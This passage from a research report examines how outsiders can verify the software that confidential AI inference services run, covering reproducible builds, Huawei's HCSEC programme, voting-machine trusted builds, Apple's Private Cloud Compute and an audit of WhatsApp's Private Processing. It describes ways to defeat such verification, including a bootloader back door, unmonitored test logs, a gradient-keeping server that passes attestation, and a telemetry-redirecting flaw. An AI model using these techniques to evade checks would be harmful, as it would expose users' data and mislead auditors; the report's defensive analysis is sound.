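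Six of the 12 interviewees said that developers have limited control over the build environment, which was the most common complaint. In a large organisation, a separate team may run the machines that compile releases, so a developer who wants a fixed folder name has to persuade that team to change a shared system. Another interviewee said that companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this" and do not want to spend staff time on it.

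Making a build reproducible seems to take a modest amount of time. One team assigned an employee to the problem full-time and had a repeatable build after five or six weeks. The developer who treated reproducibility as a priority estimated that it took 5% to 10% of development effort over the years, with some months devoted to nothing else. His company advertises the feature, but he found that customers lose interest once they learn what verification involves, and are content to tick it off a checklist. Trail of Bits similarly observed in 2024 that hardly anyone verifies enclave builds.

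More than 95% of Debian's packages were reproducible before the project required it, a rate that Malka and colleagues connect with Debian's strict quality policies. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the next release would exclude new packages that cannot be reproduced and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Volunteers who want their packages in Debian now have a reason to fix problems such as timestamps.

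One interviewee pointed out a security risk of publishing source code. For outsiders to verify the new binary after an urgent security fix, developers must publish the new source immediately, but attackers can read it too and may exploit the flaw before users have updated.

### What carries over to AI inference

The 8.7% figure is a poor estimate for AI services. Of the 115 deployments, 95 use SGX, which isolates a single program, whereas AI inference normally needs a whole virtual machine and a graphics processor. The 27 that the researchers tried to rebuild include blockchains, databases and development kits, but no server built for language models. Many came from small teams with little reason to make verification easy, so a large AI company that wanted to could probably do better. But most of the sample was open source, and a company that keeps its serving code secret would have failed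 at the first step.

The amount of software in an enclave may not by itself determine whether it can be rebuilt. The researchers reproduced four of the 14 non-academic deployments on SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, and six of the 65 on SGX. The difference could be chance (p = 0.099), but it does not support one interviewee's view that enclaves holding whole virtual machines make reproducibility "virtually impossible to guarantee". None of these deployments involved closed GPU libraries or kernels compiled after launch.

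The researchers conclude that no inherently difficult technical problem prevented rebuilding, and that most failures came from missing documentation and low priority. The nine failures with a known cause support this conclusion. Three needed only details that the developers already had, three came from certificates or keys that the developers had chosen to build in, and three involved dependencies that were unavailable or unknown. But these nine cases come only from teams that answered, and the unexplained failures could include harder problems. The study is therefore good evidence that developers neglected rebuilding, but weaker evidence that more effort would fix every failure.

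Ternoa's developers could not reconstruct the inputs to their own release, and an AI company that updates its stack every week could lose track of its inputs in the same way. If it wants an auditor to repeat a build next year, it has to save the compilers, packages and settings at release. It could instead compile inside an enclave, as *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes. If the company relies on rebuilding and keeps its source secret, it must also decide who gets access to the source to rebuild the software.

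## Rebuilding under confidentiality: Huawei's code in Britain and certified voting machines

A company can let an appointed examiner verify its build without making the source code public. The examiner compiles the source in private and compares the result with the product in use. Britain tried this with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the United States has a related procedure for voting machines. Neither case involved AI, so both apply to AI companies only by analogy.

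### Who had access to Huawei's code

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei and the British government agreed to set it up because of the security risks of using Huawei's equipment in British telephone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the government had a good deal of control over it. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) explains that staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the programme of work. The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

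The centre's new building had to satisfy both the government and Huawei that the code was safe there. Government teams judged it secure enough, and Huawei's headquarters separately accredited it to hold all the company's source code (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and had struggled to recruit them. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications and made 12 offers, partly because many applicants could not get the required clearance (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2016).

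### What counted as a match

HCSEC's staff reviewed source code for security flaws and wanted to confirm that the operators' equipment ran that same code. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this "binary equivalence", meaning that HCSEC could compile a product from source and get a binary "equivalent to (not necessarily identical to)" the one Huawei had released. The NCSC expected any differences to be easy to explain.

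This is a looser standard than a reproducible build. An examiner who has both files can see that they differ only in a timestamp and accept the match, but a customer who sees only a hash has no way to tell what caused a mismatch.

### What blocked the match

HCSEC first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply the full code and the build environments. It delivered the source code again during 2017, and the HCSEC Oversight Board (2018) noted that every new package contained more code than before.

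The centre had therefore been reviewing incomplete source for up to seven years. Reviewers who only read code, as some AI companies' hired reviewers do, can easily overlook a missing file if nothing in the code they see refers to it. A rebuild is much more likely to reveal the missing file, because the compiler stops or the result differs.

Huawei's own engineers found that their build process did not give repeatable results, so having the full source was not enough to verify the released versions. They and HCSEC began working on repeatable builds for four pilot products from different product lines. By the 2018 report, HCSEC could rebuild one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, to match the released version. The board expected the other three, from the 4G, mobile core and optical transmission lines, to follow within months, and all remaining products by mid-2020.

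A year later no British operator had been able to install the matching broadband version, because it depended on versions of other software that their networks could not accommodate. HCSEC had not finished checking any of the other three. It had also investigated why the builds were so hard to repeat, and the HCSEC Oversight Board published the results in 2019:

- The virtual machines used for building were not clean at the start, and many held leftovers from earlier builds.
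- Some compilers were long out of support, and some were non-deterministic or optimised code differently depending on settings in the environment.
- Components with the same version number sometimes contained significantly different code.
- HCSEC could not easily recreate many of the build environments.

One product, a 4G base station, contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. The next major release had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

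HCSEC and the NCSC concluded that Huawei should rebuild its build process from scratch, and questioned whether the equivalence programme was worth continuing as it stood. HCSEC had described many of the same problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time.

The programme continued, and by the 2020 report HCSEC had verified eight product builds. The board said this gave confidence that HCSEC had inspected the specific products deployed in British networks. But Huawei was still achieving each match through a special project for Britain rather than through its normal build process, and the NCSC doubted this would last.

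Britain's four operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, with very large patches between them, and HCSEC had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five came from a single global product line. The NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so HCSEC could not use reviews of Huawei products in other countries.

The HCSEC Oversight Board again reported eight satisfactory product builds in its account of 2020, without saying whether they were the same eight. Huawei had promised binary equivalence from December 2020 for official releases of all its network products sold in Britain. The account stops at the end of that month, too early to show whether Huawei kept the promise.

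### What the board concluded about assurance

In its third annual report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board still accepted that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 it lowered this to "limited assurance" because HCSEC could not trace the source code it examined to the software in use. The board kept that level in 2019 and in 2020, after the eight matches.

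By 2020 the main obstacle was the quality of the code. HCSEC had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 and found more in 2019. The NCSC attributed these to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. The board had pointed out in 2019 that linking source to binary does not show whether the software is well made or secure. The eight matches confirmed that the operators were running code that HCSEC had inspected and found to be poor.

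Access to the source was useful even when the rebuild failed. HCSEC found flaws that operators could then fix or work around, and the NCSC said that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre understood the defects fairly well.

HCSEC had reason to examine the binary as well as the source. Huawei's internal rules required programmers to use safe memory-copying functions, which check sizes. In the 4G base station's source, HCSEC found lines that redefined a safe function as an unsafe one, so a reviewer could see a call to the safe function where the compiler produced a call to the unsafe one. In the binary for one of the station's circuit boards, about 11% of direct calls to memory-copying functions went to unsafe versions.

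### Voting machines and the trusted build

American voting-machine makers also keep much of their source code private. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which Congress created in 2002, certifies voting systems after laboratories it accredits have tested them. Federal law makes participation voluntary. The EAC's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) sets out the current rules for the laboratories.

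HCSEC tried to reproduce a binary that Huawei had already made, whereas in the American procedure the test laboratory makes the binary itself. According to an archived EAC guide, once the commission has approved the test report, the laboratory performs a "trusted build", compiling the system in a controlled environment. The manufacturer then supplies tools that election officials can use to identify the certified software.

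The laboratory also leaves a record. According to EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023), it must deposit several things with the commission before final certification:

- the source code and its file signatures, which are hashes of the files;
- a detailed description of the build environment;
- the executable code;
- documents showing that the system met the requirements.

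According to the EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*, the programme is meant to help local officials when they accept a delivery of machines and when they verify the system before an election. An official can hash the installed files and compare the hashes with those for the certified build.

The official's check depends on how she obtains the hash. A machine with malicious software could report the hash she expects, which is why an enclave relies on the processor to measure the software. The official has the machine in front of her, so she can instead take out the storage and read it on a computer she trusts.

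The trusted build avoids most of the problems that HCSEC had. It doesn't matter if the compiler writes the time into the file, because the laboratory's binary is the one that receives the certificate. But everyone else has to trust that the laboratory compiled the source it reviewed, with sound tools. As one precaution, the build system of the voting-system maker VotingWorks checks every third-party tool against a known hash, checksum or digital signature, according to the company's *Hash/Checksum Verification of Dependencies*.

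### What an examiner of an AI company would need

An examiner of an AI company would first need the complete source, including filters, configuration and build scripts. Because Huawei's packages were incomplete, the examiner should probably take the code directly from the AI company's repository. The NCSC did something like this in June 2018, when it chose a component and had queries about it run on Huawei's live development database in Shanghai. The results showed an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions approved for use.

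The auditor would also need the build environment, with the exact compilers and clean machines to run them on. That would let her recompile any pieces the company normally takes from a cache. She could not examine the chip vendor's closed libraries unless the vendor agreed to a separate examination.

AI inference differs most from both cases in who holds the machines. British operators had Huawei's equipment in their own networks, and election officials have the voting machines. An AI company keeps its servers, so an examiner who has matched the binary to the source code would also need remote attestation to show customers that the servers run it.

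A customer's check needs an exact hash, so binary equivalence would not be enough by itself. The examiner could compare her binary with the company's, explain every difference, and endorse the hash of the company's version. Alternatively, she could compile the software herself and have the company deploy her binary, as in the voting-machine procedure. This second approach needs no reproducible build, but every release, including urgent security fixes, has to wait for her. Either way, kernels that the server compiles after launch need separate attention.

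An AI examiner might be harder to staff than HCSEC was in Banbury. HCSEC needed people who understood telephone networks and could pass vetting. An AI examiner would need people who can read GPU code, and the companies it examines want to hire them too.

### How the pace of releases changes the cost

In 2018 HCSEC's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and three evaluations of operators' wider deployments. The NCSC aimed for HCSEC to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. An AI service that changes its software weekly would have about 104 releases in that time.

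It does not follow that the examination would cost 104 times as much. After the first full review, the yearly cost is roughly

n·b + L/s,

where n is the number of releases, b the working days needed to rebuild each one, L the number of lines changed during the year, and s the number of lines a reviewer can read in a day. Suppose that the company changes 100,000 lines a year and a reviewer reads 1,000 a day. Reading then takes 100 days, whether the changes arrive in four releases or in 250. If each rebuild takes a day of manual work, four releases add four days and 250 releases add 250 days. If an automated system cuts the work to a twentieth of a day, 250 releases add only 12.5 days. (All these numbers are invented.)

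So frequent releases create a lot of work mainly when each rebuild is a separate project, as it was at Huawei. The NCSC had asked for an automated process and a single build, and an AI company that wanted frequent examination would need the same. The estimate also assumes that the reviewer can easily see what changed. HCSEC often could not, because small changes in Huawei's version numbers did not always mean small changes in the code. If an AI company ran five substantially different versions for different chips or customers, the reviewer could have up to five times as much to read.

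Frequent releases also leave the examiner less time to read the source before deployment. The examiner could rebuild each release automatically, publish its hash, store the source and read the changes later. Customers would then know that the running software came from source that the company could no longer alter or deny. But they might use a harmful version for weeks before anyone read the code. The American procedure requires examination before deployment, and a manufacturer has to submit a change order to apply a security patch to a certified system.

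### Whether the public can trust the examiner

Members of the public cannot repeat any of this work. They have to trust that the examiner was competent, honest and free to report the findings, and what the examiner publishes can look correct even if one of these conditions was not met.

The NCSC reviewed HCSEC's technical competence, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited its independence from Huawei each year. The arrangement still depended on Huawei's cooperation and on other governments. US trade restrictions imposed in 2019 on Huawei's British company, which then included HCSEC, delayed some equipment purchases. Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company in November 2020 so that it could keep working. In the same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC analysed, and the board objected.

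One reply to the objection is to appoint several examiners. Each would receive the source in confidence, rebuild it on her own machines and publish only the hash of the result. A customer's software could refuse any measurement that fewer than, say, three of five examiners had published. To pass off a false hash, the company would have to deceive or corrupt three of them. Suppose that there were only three examiners, all of whom had to agree, and that each had a 5% chance of endorsing a false hash, independently of the others. The chance that all three did so would be

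0.05³ = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000.

However, the examiners would not be fully independent, because if they all used the same tampered compiler, they would all get the same wrong hash. Matching hashes also show only that the examiners compiled the same thing. Each examiner would still have to say whether she had read the source and what she thought of it. They could also publish a hash of the source to confirm that they had all reviewed the same code.

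This arrangement also makes a reproducible build necessary again, since examiners who get equivalent but slightly different binaries will publish different hashes. Neither existing programme would be a ready model, because HCSEC could not draw on reviews from abroad, and an American manufacturer hires a laboratory to do the trusted build, so nobody else has to reproduce it. A company with valuable source code would also have to allow that code into five buildings instead of one. It might prefer to have an enclave compile the code, or to give the examiners only the finished binaries.

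## Publishing the binaries: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple publishes the finished binaries for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac, so that anyone can inspect them. Such requests are common. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that a Mac sends text to PCC even to summarise an email, without telling the user.

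PCC's servers must decrypt a request before a model can process it, so users' privacy depends on what the software does with the text. Apple promises that the software deletes the text after answering and never exposes it to anyone else, including Apple's staff. Publishing the binaries lets outsiders test these promises while most of the source stays secret.

### How a phone decides which servers to trust

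Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 announcement of the service, describes a process with five main steps:

1. Apple adds the measurements of all the code in a new release to a transparency log. It cannot remove them later without detection.
2. A server starts the release. Its Secure Enclave (Apple's name for a security processor in its chips) loads a signed list of permitted programs, and the server refuses to run any others.
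3. A phone with a request receives a short list of servers that are probably free. It checks each server's certificate and attestation report, and looks for the reported measurements in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it.
5. Apple publishes the release's software images, which researchers can download and compare with the measurements in the log.

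In Private Cloud Compute, the whole server runs the measured software, rather than just an enclave inside an ordinary server. Apple also left out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use.

The log supplies the reference value, and the image is the software that value identifies. With the images behind `7c3a` and `b91e`, the auditor in the worked example could compare the two and find the altered instructions without the source. She would still have to work out from machine code that those instructions enable prompt storage. But she wouldn't need a reproducible build, because she would be reading the same binary that the servers run.

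The log also makes it hard for Apple to prepare a special version of the server software for one user. Phones won't send requests to servers running unlogged software, so that version would need a public entry. Apple would also struggle to direct that user's requests to it, because an outside company relays them and hides the phone's network address.

Two problems with inference stacks are smaller in PCC. Apple says its servers cannot create new executable code while running, so no kernel can appear after the measurement. Apple could impose this rule because it wrote its own inference software in Swift, which is compiled in advance. The other problem is that an attestation report covers only one machine. When a PCC server relies on another, it checks that server's attestation on the phone's behalf. This description comes from the contents list of Apple's security guide, as copied by ConductAtlas,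 which tracks changes to companies' documents.

### What Apple publishes and what it withholds

| Material | What outsiders get | What they do not get |
|---|---|---|
| Binaries | Images of every production release, including the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware in unencrypted form | Symbols, the names that programmers gave to functions |
| Source | Selected security components, under a limited-use licence | The rest of the source, or a way to match it to the binaries |
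| Research environment | The server software in a virtual machine on a Mac | The production hardware, and the exact production kernel and boot process |
| Models | Demonstration models | The models that answer users' requests |

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) names the components whose source code Apple released, including the code that creates and checks attestation reports, the program on a user's device that enforces the log check, and the program that filters what a server may write to its logs. Dittmar and colleagues point out that PCC's builds are not reproducible, so nobody outside Apple can confirm that this source code produced the published binaries. The source code can still help researchers navigate the binaries.

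The Virtual Research Environment runs on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. A researcher can start a published release, send it requests, modify it and watch it in a debugger. Most of the programs are identical to those in production, but Apple adapted the kernel and the boot process for the virtual machine and simulates the Secure Enclave. A fault that depends on the real hardware, or on many servers working together, might not appear in the virtual machine.

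Apple also pays for reports of flaws. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's code with arbitrary privileges, up to $250,000 for a remote attack that extracts users' request data from the protected system, and up to $100,000 for an attack from a privileged network position that makes a server run unattested code. Nobody is obliged to examine Apple's images, whereas HCSEC had paid staff to examine Huawei's products. A researcher who spends three months on an image without finding a flaw receives no payment, and the public may never learn about the work.

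Outsiders know least about the models. Apple promised to publish the operating system, applications and "all relevant executables", but model weights are not executables. Apple says that model files have the same protection against tampering as the code. That should stop an intruder from swapping a model, but it doesn't let outsiders find out which model Apple installed.

Dittmar and colleagues had to study PCC's model by asking it questions. They tested it from December 2025 to early March 2026, and reran some questions to see whether the model had changed. The answers stayed the same, although Apple had announced a new model in January. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, the model scored noticeably below Apple's published result when they put five worked examples in the prompt, as Apple had done in 2024. They list several possible reasons, including that their settings differed from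 Apple's and that Apple may have tested a slightly different model. A hash of the model file would have helped to check whether the models differed.

### What inspection has found

A researcher at the security company Sentry used the virtual environment to find a serious flaw in the program that installs a server's software during startup. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker who supplied the server's configuration could make this program write files with full administrator rights. The researcher used the flaw to redirect the server's telemetry, including data about its AI requests, to a machine he controlled. Apple paid him $150,000.

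A phone's checks would not have revealed this flaw, because the faulty program belonged to a genuine release and a server running it could still produce a valid attestation report. The published source seems to have helped the researcher, since it showed that a function meant to validate part of the configuration was empty. An empty function is obvious in source code, but a compiler may leave no trace of it in the binary.

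Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service and found a discrepancy with the published source code. Each request contains an encrypted token showing that the device is allowed to use PCC, and the published source includes a check of the token's signature. They overwrote the signature with zeros, and the server still answered as long as the request also carried a valid one-time token. They concluded that the check seems to be switched off. They could also use the same "one-time" token between two and five times.

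These faults concern access to the service and don't by themselves expose anyone's prompts. But a reviewer who had read only the source would have believed the servers check the signature. If a setting outside the image turns the check off, she could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the binary.

Binaries do have one advantage over source, in that they contain what the compiler produced. A researcher who reads Apple's images would not be fooled by a redefined function like the one in Huawei's source.

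### What inspection can miss

In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested how much a phone's checks can establish on their own. They studied Apple Reference Image, which uses PCC to certify that a photograph came from an iPhone's camera. PCC has to read the raw photograph to do this, so they asked whether it could also learn from the photograph without the phone detecting it.

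They wrote two small servers and simulated the attestation and the log on their own computers, without using PCC or its research environment. Both servers had valid entries in the simulated log. Each processed a photograph and returned it, but one also secretly kept a gradient, the set of numbers used in training to adjust a model's weights. In tests on 27 photographs, both servers passed the same checks and returned byte-for-byte identical files.

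The gradient was enough to recover the image that the server had fed to its model. Suppose that the first layer of a model computes Wx + b from an image x. The gradient for one row of W is then δx, where δ is the gradient for the matching entry of b, and so

δx / δ = x

as long as δ is not zero. Husain and Nguyen recovered images of 64 × 64 pixels this way, with a maximum error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel. The gradient took up about 48 kilobytes. An uncompressed image of that size, with three colours per pixel and four bytes per colour, takes up 64 × 64 × 3 × 4 = 49,152 bytes, which is 48 kilobytes. The server had in effect kept a copy of the image.

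Husain and Nguyen stress that this is not evidence that Apple trains on users' photographs. The experiment shows that a phone which checks only for a valid, logged measurement would accept either server. It leaves out the main protection Apple adds, because nobody in the experiment reads the logged software. In PCC, the second server's image would become public, and a researcher could look for the code that stores gradients.

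She might not find it, because without symbols she would see a function at a numbered address instead of one called `save_gradient`. In *Transparency has value*, the blogger deeglaze calls a published binary the bare minimum, and unsatisfying for people who do not analyse binaries for a living. If she did find something suspicious, she would struggle to prove intent, since a deliberate weakness can look just like an honest mistake. The guide's contents list also mentions settings and files that Apple can distribute to servers to manage their behaviour, so the image may not show everything a server will do.

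Husain and Nguyen recommend limiting what the software can store and where it can send data, and having outsiders verify those permissions. This could make review easier, because a reviewer could check a short list of permissions before trying to understand the whole program. PCC already has some limits of this kind. A server discards the encryption keys for its stored data at every reboot, and log entries can leave it only in approved formats. The flaw Sentry found shows that the code enforcing such limits also needs review.

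### The wait for the images

In 2024 Apple promised to publish each image within 90 days of adding the release to the log, or when the relevant software updates became available, whichever was sooner. Phones can use a release as soon as it is in the log, so users may rely on a measurement that nobody outside Apple can interpret for up to three months.

Suppose that a release begins to collect prompts on the day it enters the log. Apple publishes the image on day 90, and a researcher takes another 30 days to find the offending code. By then the servers could have been collecting prompts for 120 days. If Apple replaced its software every 30 days and always waited the full 90, each image would appear 60 days after the servers had stopped running it, and researchers would never be reading the current version. (Apart from the 90-day limit, these figures are invented.)

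Apple could not use the delay to escape detection forever, because the log entry is permanent and Apple would eventually have to publish the matching image or leave an obvious gap. This may deter Apple from releasing harmful software, but it does little for a user whose prompt has already leaked. An AI company that copied the scheme could shorten the delay by giving each image to an appointed auditor before deployment.

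### Who controls the attestation keys

Trail of Bits wrote its assessment, *PCC*, in June 2024, within days of the announcement and before Apple had released any code. The firm praised the security design but warned that researchers might need extensive reverse engineering to understand the images, and that this could be impossible for Apple's custom AI hardware. It also wanted to know exactly what information the servers' logs could contain, and noted that attestation gives users limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

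Apple answered part of this in October 2024 by releasing the research environment and the source code of the log filter. The concern about reverse engineering still applied two years later, when Dittmar and colleagues still had no symbols to work with and had to reverse-engineer Apple's software on phones and Macs to confirm that it followed the published protocol.

The problem of the keys is harder to fix. Apple designs the chips, certifies them, writes the software, runs the data centres and supplies the phones that check the result. Trask and colleagues relied on the operator and the manufacturer being separate, but here Apple is both. In principle, Apple could certify a machine that reports one release and runs another.

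Apple has brought in outsiders to reduce this risk. An observer from another organisation monitors the checks on new servers when they reach the data centre. Every quarter, Apple also publishes an independent auditor's report on how it set up and protected the servers over the previous 12 months. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI services themselves. Users have to take these reports on trust, as the British public did with HCSEC's findings.

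### The move to Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, for tasks such as complex reasoning and tool use by AI agents. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still approves all the PCC software, but the hardware underneath comes from other companies.

| | Apple's own servers | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Apple | Intel, with TDX |
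| Graphics processor | Apple | NVIDIA Blackwell |
| Basis of the attestation | Apple's hardware | At least two independent vendors, for components that could leak user data |
| Data centre operator | Apple | Google |
| Approval of PCC software | Apple | Apple |

PCC now runs in a virtual machine on Google's servers, with Google's host software beneath it. An ordinary TDX deployment leaves the host outside the trusted computing base, but a malicious host may still learn secrets from side channels such as the timing of operations. Apple therefore includes the host in the trusted computing base. In a June keynote, Apple described the attestation as covering both the host and the virtual machine, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026).

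This makes the trusted computing base larger, but it also means that Apple has to let outsiders inspect the host. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack for this purpose, but they do not list its components. Neither they nor Apple mention any new source code releases from Intel or NVIDIA, so Intel's microcode and NVIDIA's GPU firmware presumably remain closed.

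Those parts can have their own flaws. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026, four months before Apple's announcement. Husain and Nguyen point out that the extension gives users additional, independent hardware roots but also more vendors, firmware and supply chains to trust.

The independent roots help with the problem of Apple owning the keys, because for the most sensitive components neither Apple nor a thief with one vendor's signing key should be able to forge the whole attestation alone. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, so adding an unauthorised machine should leave a record. But Apple still writes the phone software that accepts or rejects the evidence.

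Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview. It promised to update its security guide later in the year and to publish all the binaries, but gave no deadline for the binaries. It also plans to let researchers use live PCC servers in a research mode, which would allow hardware tests that the virtual environment cannot support.

It is unclear from the announcement whether Apple's ban on creating code at run time still applies on Google Cloud. Apple could enforce that ban on its own servers because it controlled the chips and the inference software. If PCC's software on Google Cloud compiles kernels after startup, as vLLM does, researchers will need the published images to include the compiler and its inputs.

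## Hiring reviewers to read private source: WhatsApp and Google

A company that wants to keep its source code secret can hire a security firm to read it in confidence, then publish the firm's report. Meta did this in 2025 for Private Processing, the service behind WhatsApp's AI features, and Google did it for Private AI Compute, which serves its Pixel phones. The firms read code and tested running systems, but unlike the British examiners of Huawei's code, they did not try to rebuild the software and match it to the binary in use.

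### How Private Processing handles a message

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. Meta's servers therefore can't summarise a conversation unless someone in it sends them the text. Private Processing lets a user do this by tapping a button, and Meta designed the system so that its own staff can't read the text.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the route the text takes. The phone sends the encrypted text through a relay run by Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Meta. The text arrives at an enclave called the Orchestrator, which passes it to a second enclave, where a language model writes the summary. The Orchestrator then has a model in a third enclave check the summary against Meta's standards. All three enclaves use AMD's SEV-SNP, and the two that run models also use NVIDIA graphics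 processors.

Before the phone sends anything, it checks the Orchestrator's attestation report against a reference value from Cloudflare, an internet company that keeps a log of Meta's releases. Meta submits the measurement of each new image to Cloudflare, which signs it, and Meta's server sends the signed proof to the phone. The phone relies on the Orchestrator to check the other two enclaves.

Meta planned to publish the enclave images for researchers to inspect, much as Apple does, but to show the model weights and prompts only to outside reviewers who had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Users also have to trust the WhatsApp app to carry out the checks, and its source code is not public.

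### What Trail of Bits examined

Trail of Bits reviewed the service from 3 to 28 February 2025, before its launch. Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on the review, with two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code of the app and the enclave images. They had the full source code, Meta's documentation and access to running machines. In some tests they modified the hypervisor, the host software that controls a virtual machine, to find out what a hostile operator could do.

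They returned in April and May for five engineer-days to check Meta's fixes. The final report is dated 26 August 2025. Trail of Bits published its account of the work, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, on 7 April 2026.

Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or that the service kept it afterwards. They found 28 problems, eight of high severity. Meta resolved 16 and partly resolved four. It left eight open, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each.

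The consultants did not examine AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, Fastly's relay or Cloudflare's monitoring of the log. They also did not comprehensively analyze the open-source Llama software that ran the models. An auditor of an AI service would probably want to know more about that software than about almost anything else in the enclave.

### Why nobody outside Meta could rebuild the images

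One high-severity finding, TOB-WAPI-18, was that Meta had no reproducible builds and no verifiable list of the components in an image. The file system combined public packages from CentOS Linux with binaries that Meta had compiled from its own code, so an outsider lacked some of the source. The bootloader, which starts the virtual machine, was even harder to trace because someone at Meta compiled it by hand and put it in internal storage, where the deployment system fetched it.

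A change to a single instruction in one of these binaries could be enough to add a back door. Hess and colleagues imagine a developer who replaces the bootloader with one that compares only the first four bytes of the operating system's hash with the expected value, instead of all 32. Four bytes can take

2³² ≈ 4.3 billion

values. At a million attempts per second (an invented rate), the developer would need about 72 minutes on average to find a malicious file that passes. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which nobody can make. The altered bootloader would behave normally in ordinary tests, and its measurement would enter the log as part of a legitimate release.

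The review applied a standard of "eventual transparency", which allows an image to contain malicious code as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. Hess and colleagues concluded that Private Processing did not meet even this standard when they first examined it, because a single engineer could have added malicious code that Meta's own security staff would probably never find.

The finding also limits what anyone can conclude from a private review. The consultants could read all the source, but reading it did not show that it had produced the image. They told Meta that each published image should correspond to a single saved version of the source, so that hired reviewers would know which code to read.

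For the short term, the reviewers recommended that Meta build every binary automatically from source in its repository and prevent engineers from altering a stored binary unnoticed. The build system should compute the hashes for the log, and two engineers on separate teams should have to approve each hash before it is published. In the long term, Meta should work towards images that outsiders can reproduce in full. It could start with instructions for rebuilding the bootloader, the Linux kernel and the initial file system from public sources.

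Meta replied that it had set up automatic builds that verify each binary's origin, and that it was working to make its builds more reproducible. The consultants checked the changes and found that every binary either came from version-controlled source or appeared in a version-controlled list of checksums. Meta had also switched to vLLM, an open-source serving engine, in the enclave that writes summaries. The consultants marked the finding "partially resolved" because outsiders still could not confirm the images by reviewing source code.

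These changes mainly help Meta supervise its own engineers. A developer would now find it much harder to slip in a different bootloader, but a customer has only Meta's account of the build, which at least two hired consultants have looked at. Lilly's later work on the WhatsApp kernel made one component reproducible as a proof of concept. In April 2026, Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge for Meta.

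### What an outsider could learn from the log

Researchers can inspect an image they cannot rebuild, but only if they know it exists. To examine everything that handles WhatsApp users' messages, they would need a complete list of the images in use. Hess and colleagues found five weaknesses in the log that was supposed to provide that list.

The most serious finding, TOB-WAPI-20, was that phones did not check which log a proof came from. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored. An engineer could have registered a malicious image in a test log, and phones would have accepted it, but researchers monitoring the main log would not have seen it. Meta fixed this by giving phones a list of trusted logs.

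TOB-WAPI-23 describes another way weights and prompts could be missing from the log. The enclaves checked these files against the log as they loaded them. When the consultants altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the service started anyway. After Meta's fix, the service no longer starts if the check fails.

An outsider also couldn't tell which logged images were still in use, because proofs never expired (TOB-WAPI-21). Meta could have gone back to any old image, including one with a known flaw. Proofs for enclave images now expire after three weeks, so a researcher can ignore any image whose proof Meta has not renewed.

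Meta did not resolve TOB-WAPI-27, which concerns the log's history. Cloudflare signs the log's contents in numbered periods called epochs, but nothing connects one epoch to the next. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could show one researcher a certain hash for epoch 40 and later show somebody else a different one. The two researchers would have to compare every epoch to notice. Hess and colleagues suggest computing each epoch's digest from the previous one:

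D(X+1) = SHA256(D(X), T(X+1)),

where D(X) is the digest for epoch X, T(X+1) is the next item logged, and SHA256 is a standard hash function. Any change to an old entry would then change every later digest, so two people with the same current digest would know that they had the same history. Meta answered that cheating already requires two companies to cooperate, and that future versions will depend less on trust in any one of them.

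The remaining weakness, TOB-WAPI-19, is also unresolved. The hash for a folder of weights or prompts covers the files' contents, in alphabetical order by file name, but not the names themselves. For example, a folder could hold a prompt for long conversations in a file called `long` and a prompt for short ones in a file called `short`. Renaming `long` to `ignored` and `short` to `long` would leave the hash unchanged, but the server would then use the short prompt for long conversations.

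Meta responded that these files cannot run code in the enclave, which reduces the privacy risk. But an auditor checking how an AI service behaves may care about the prompt, and this hash does not establish which prompt the server uses for which task.

### Code and settings that arrive after the measurement

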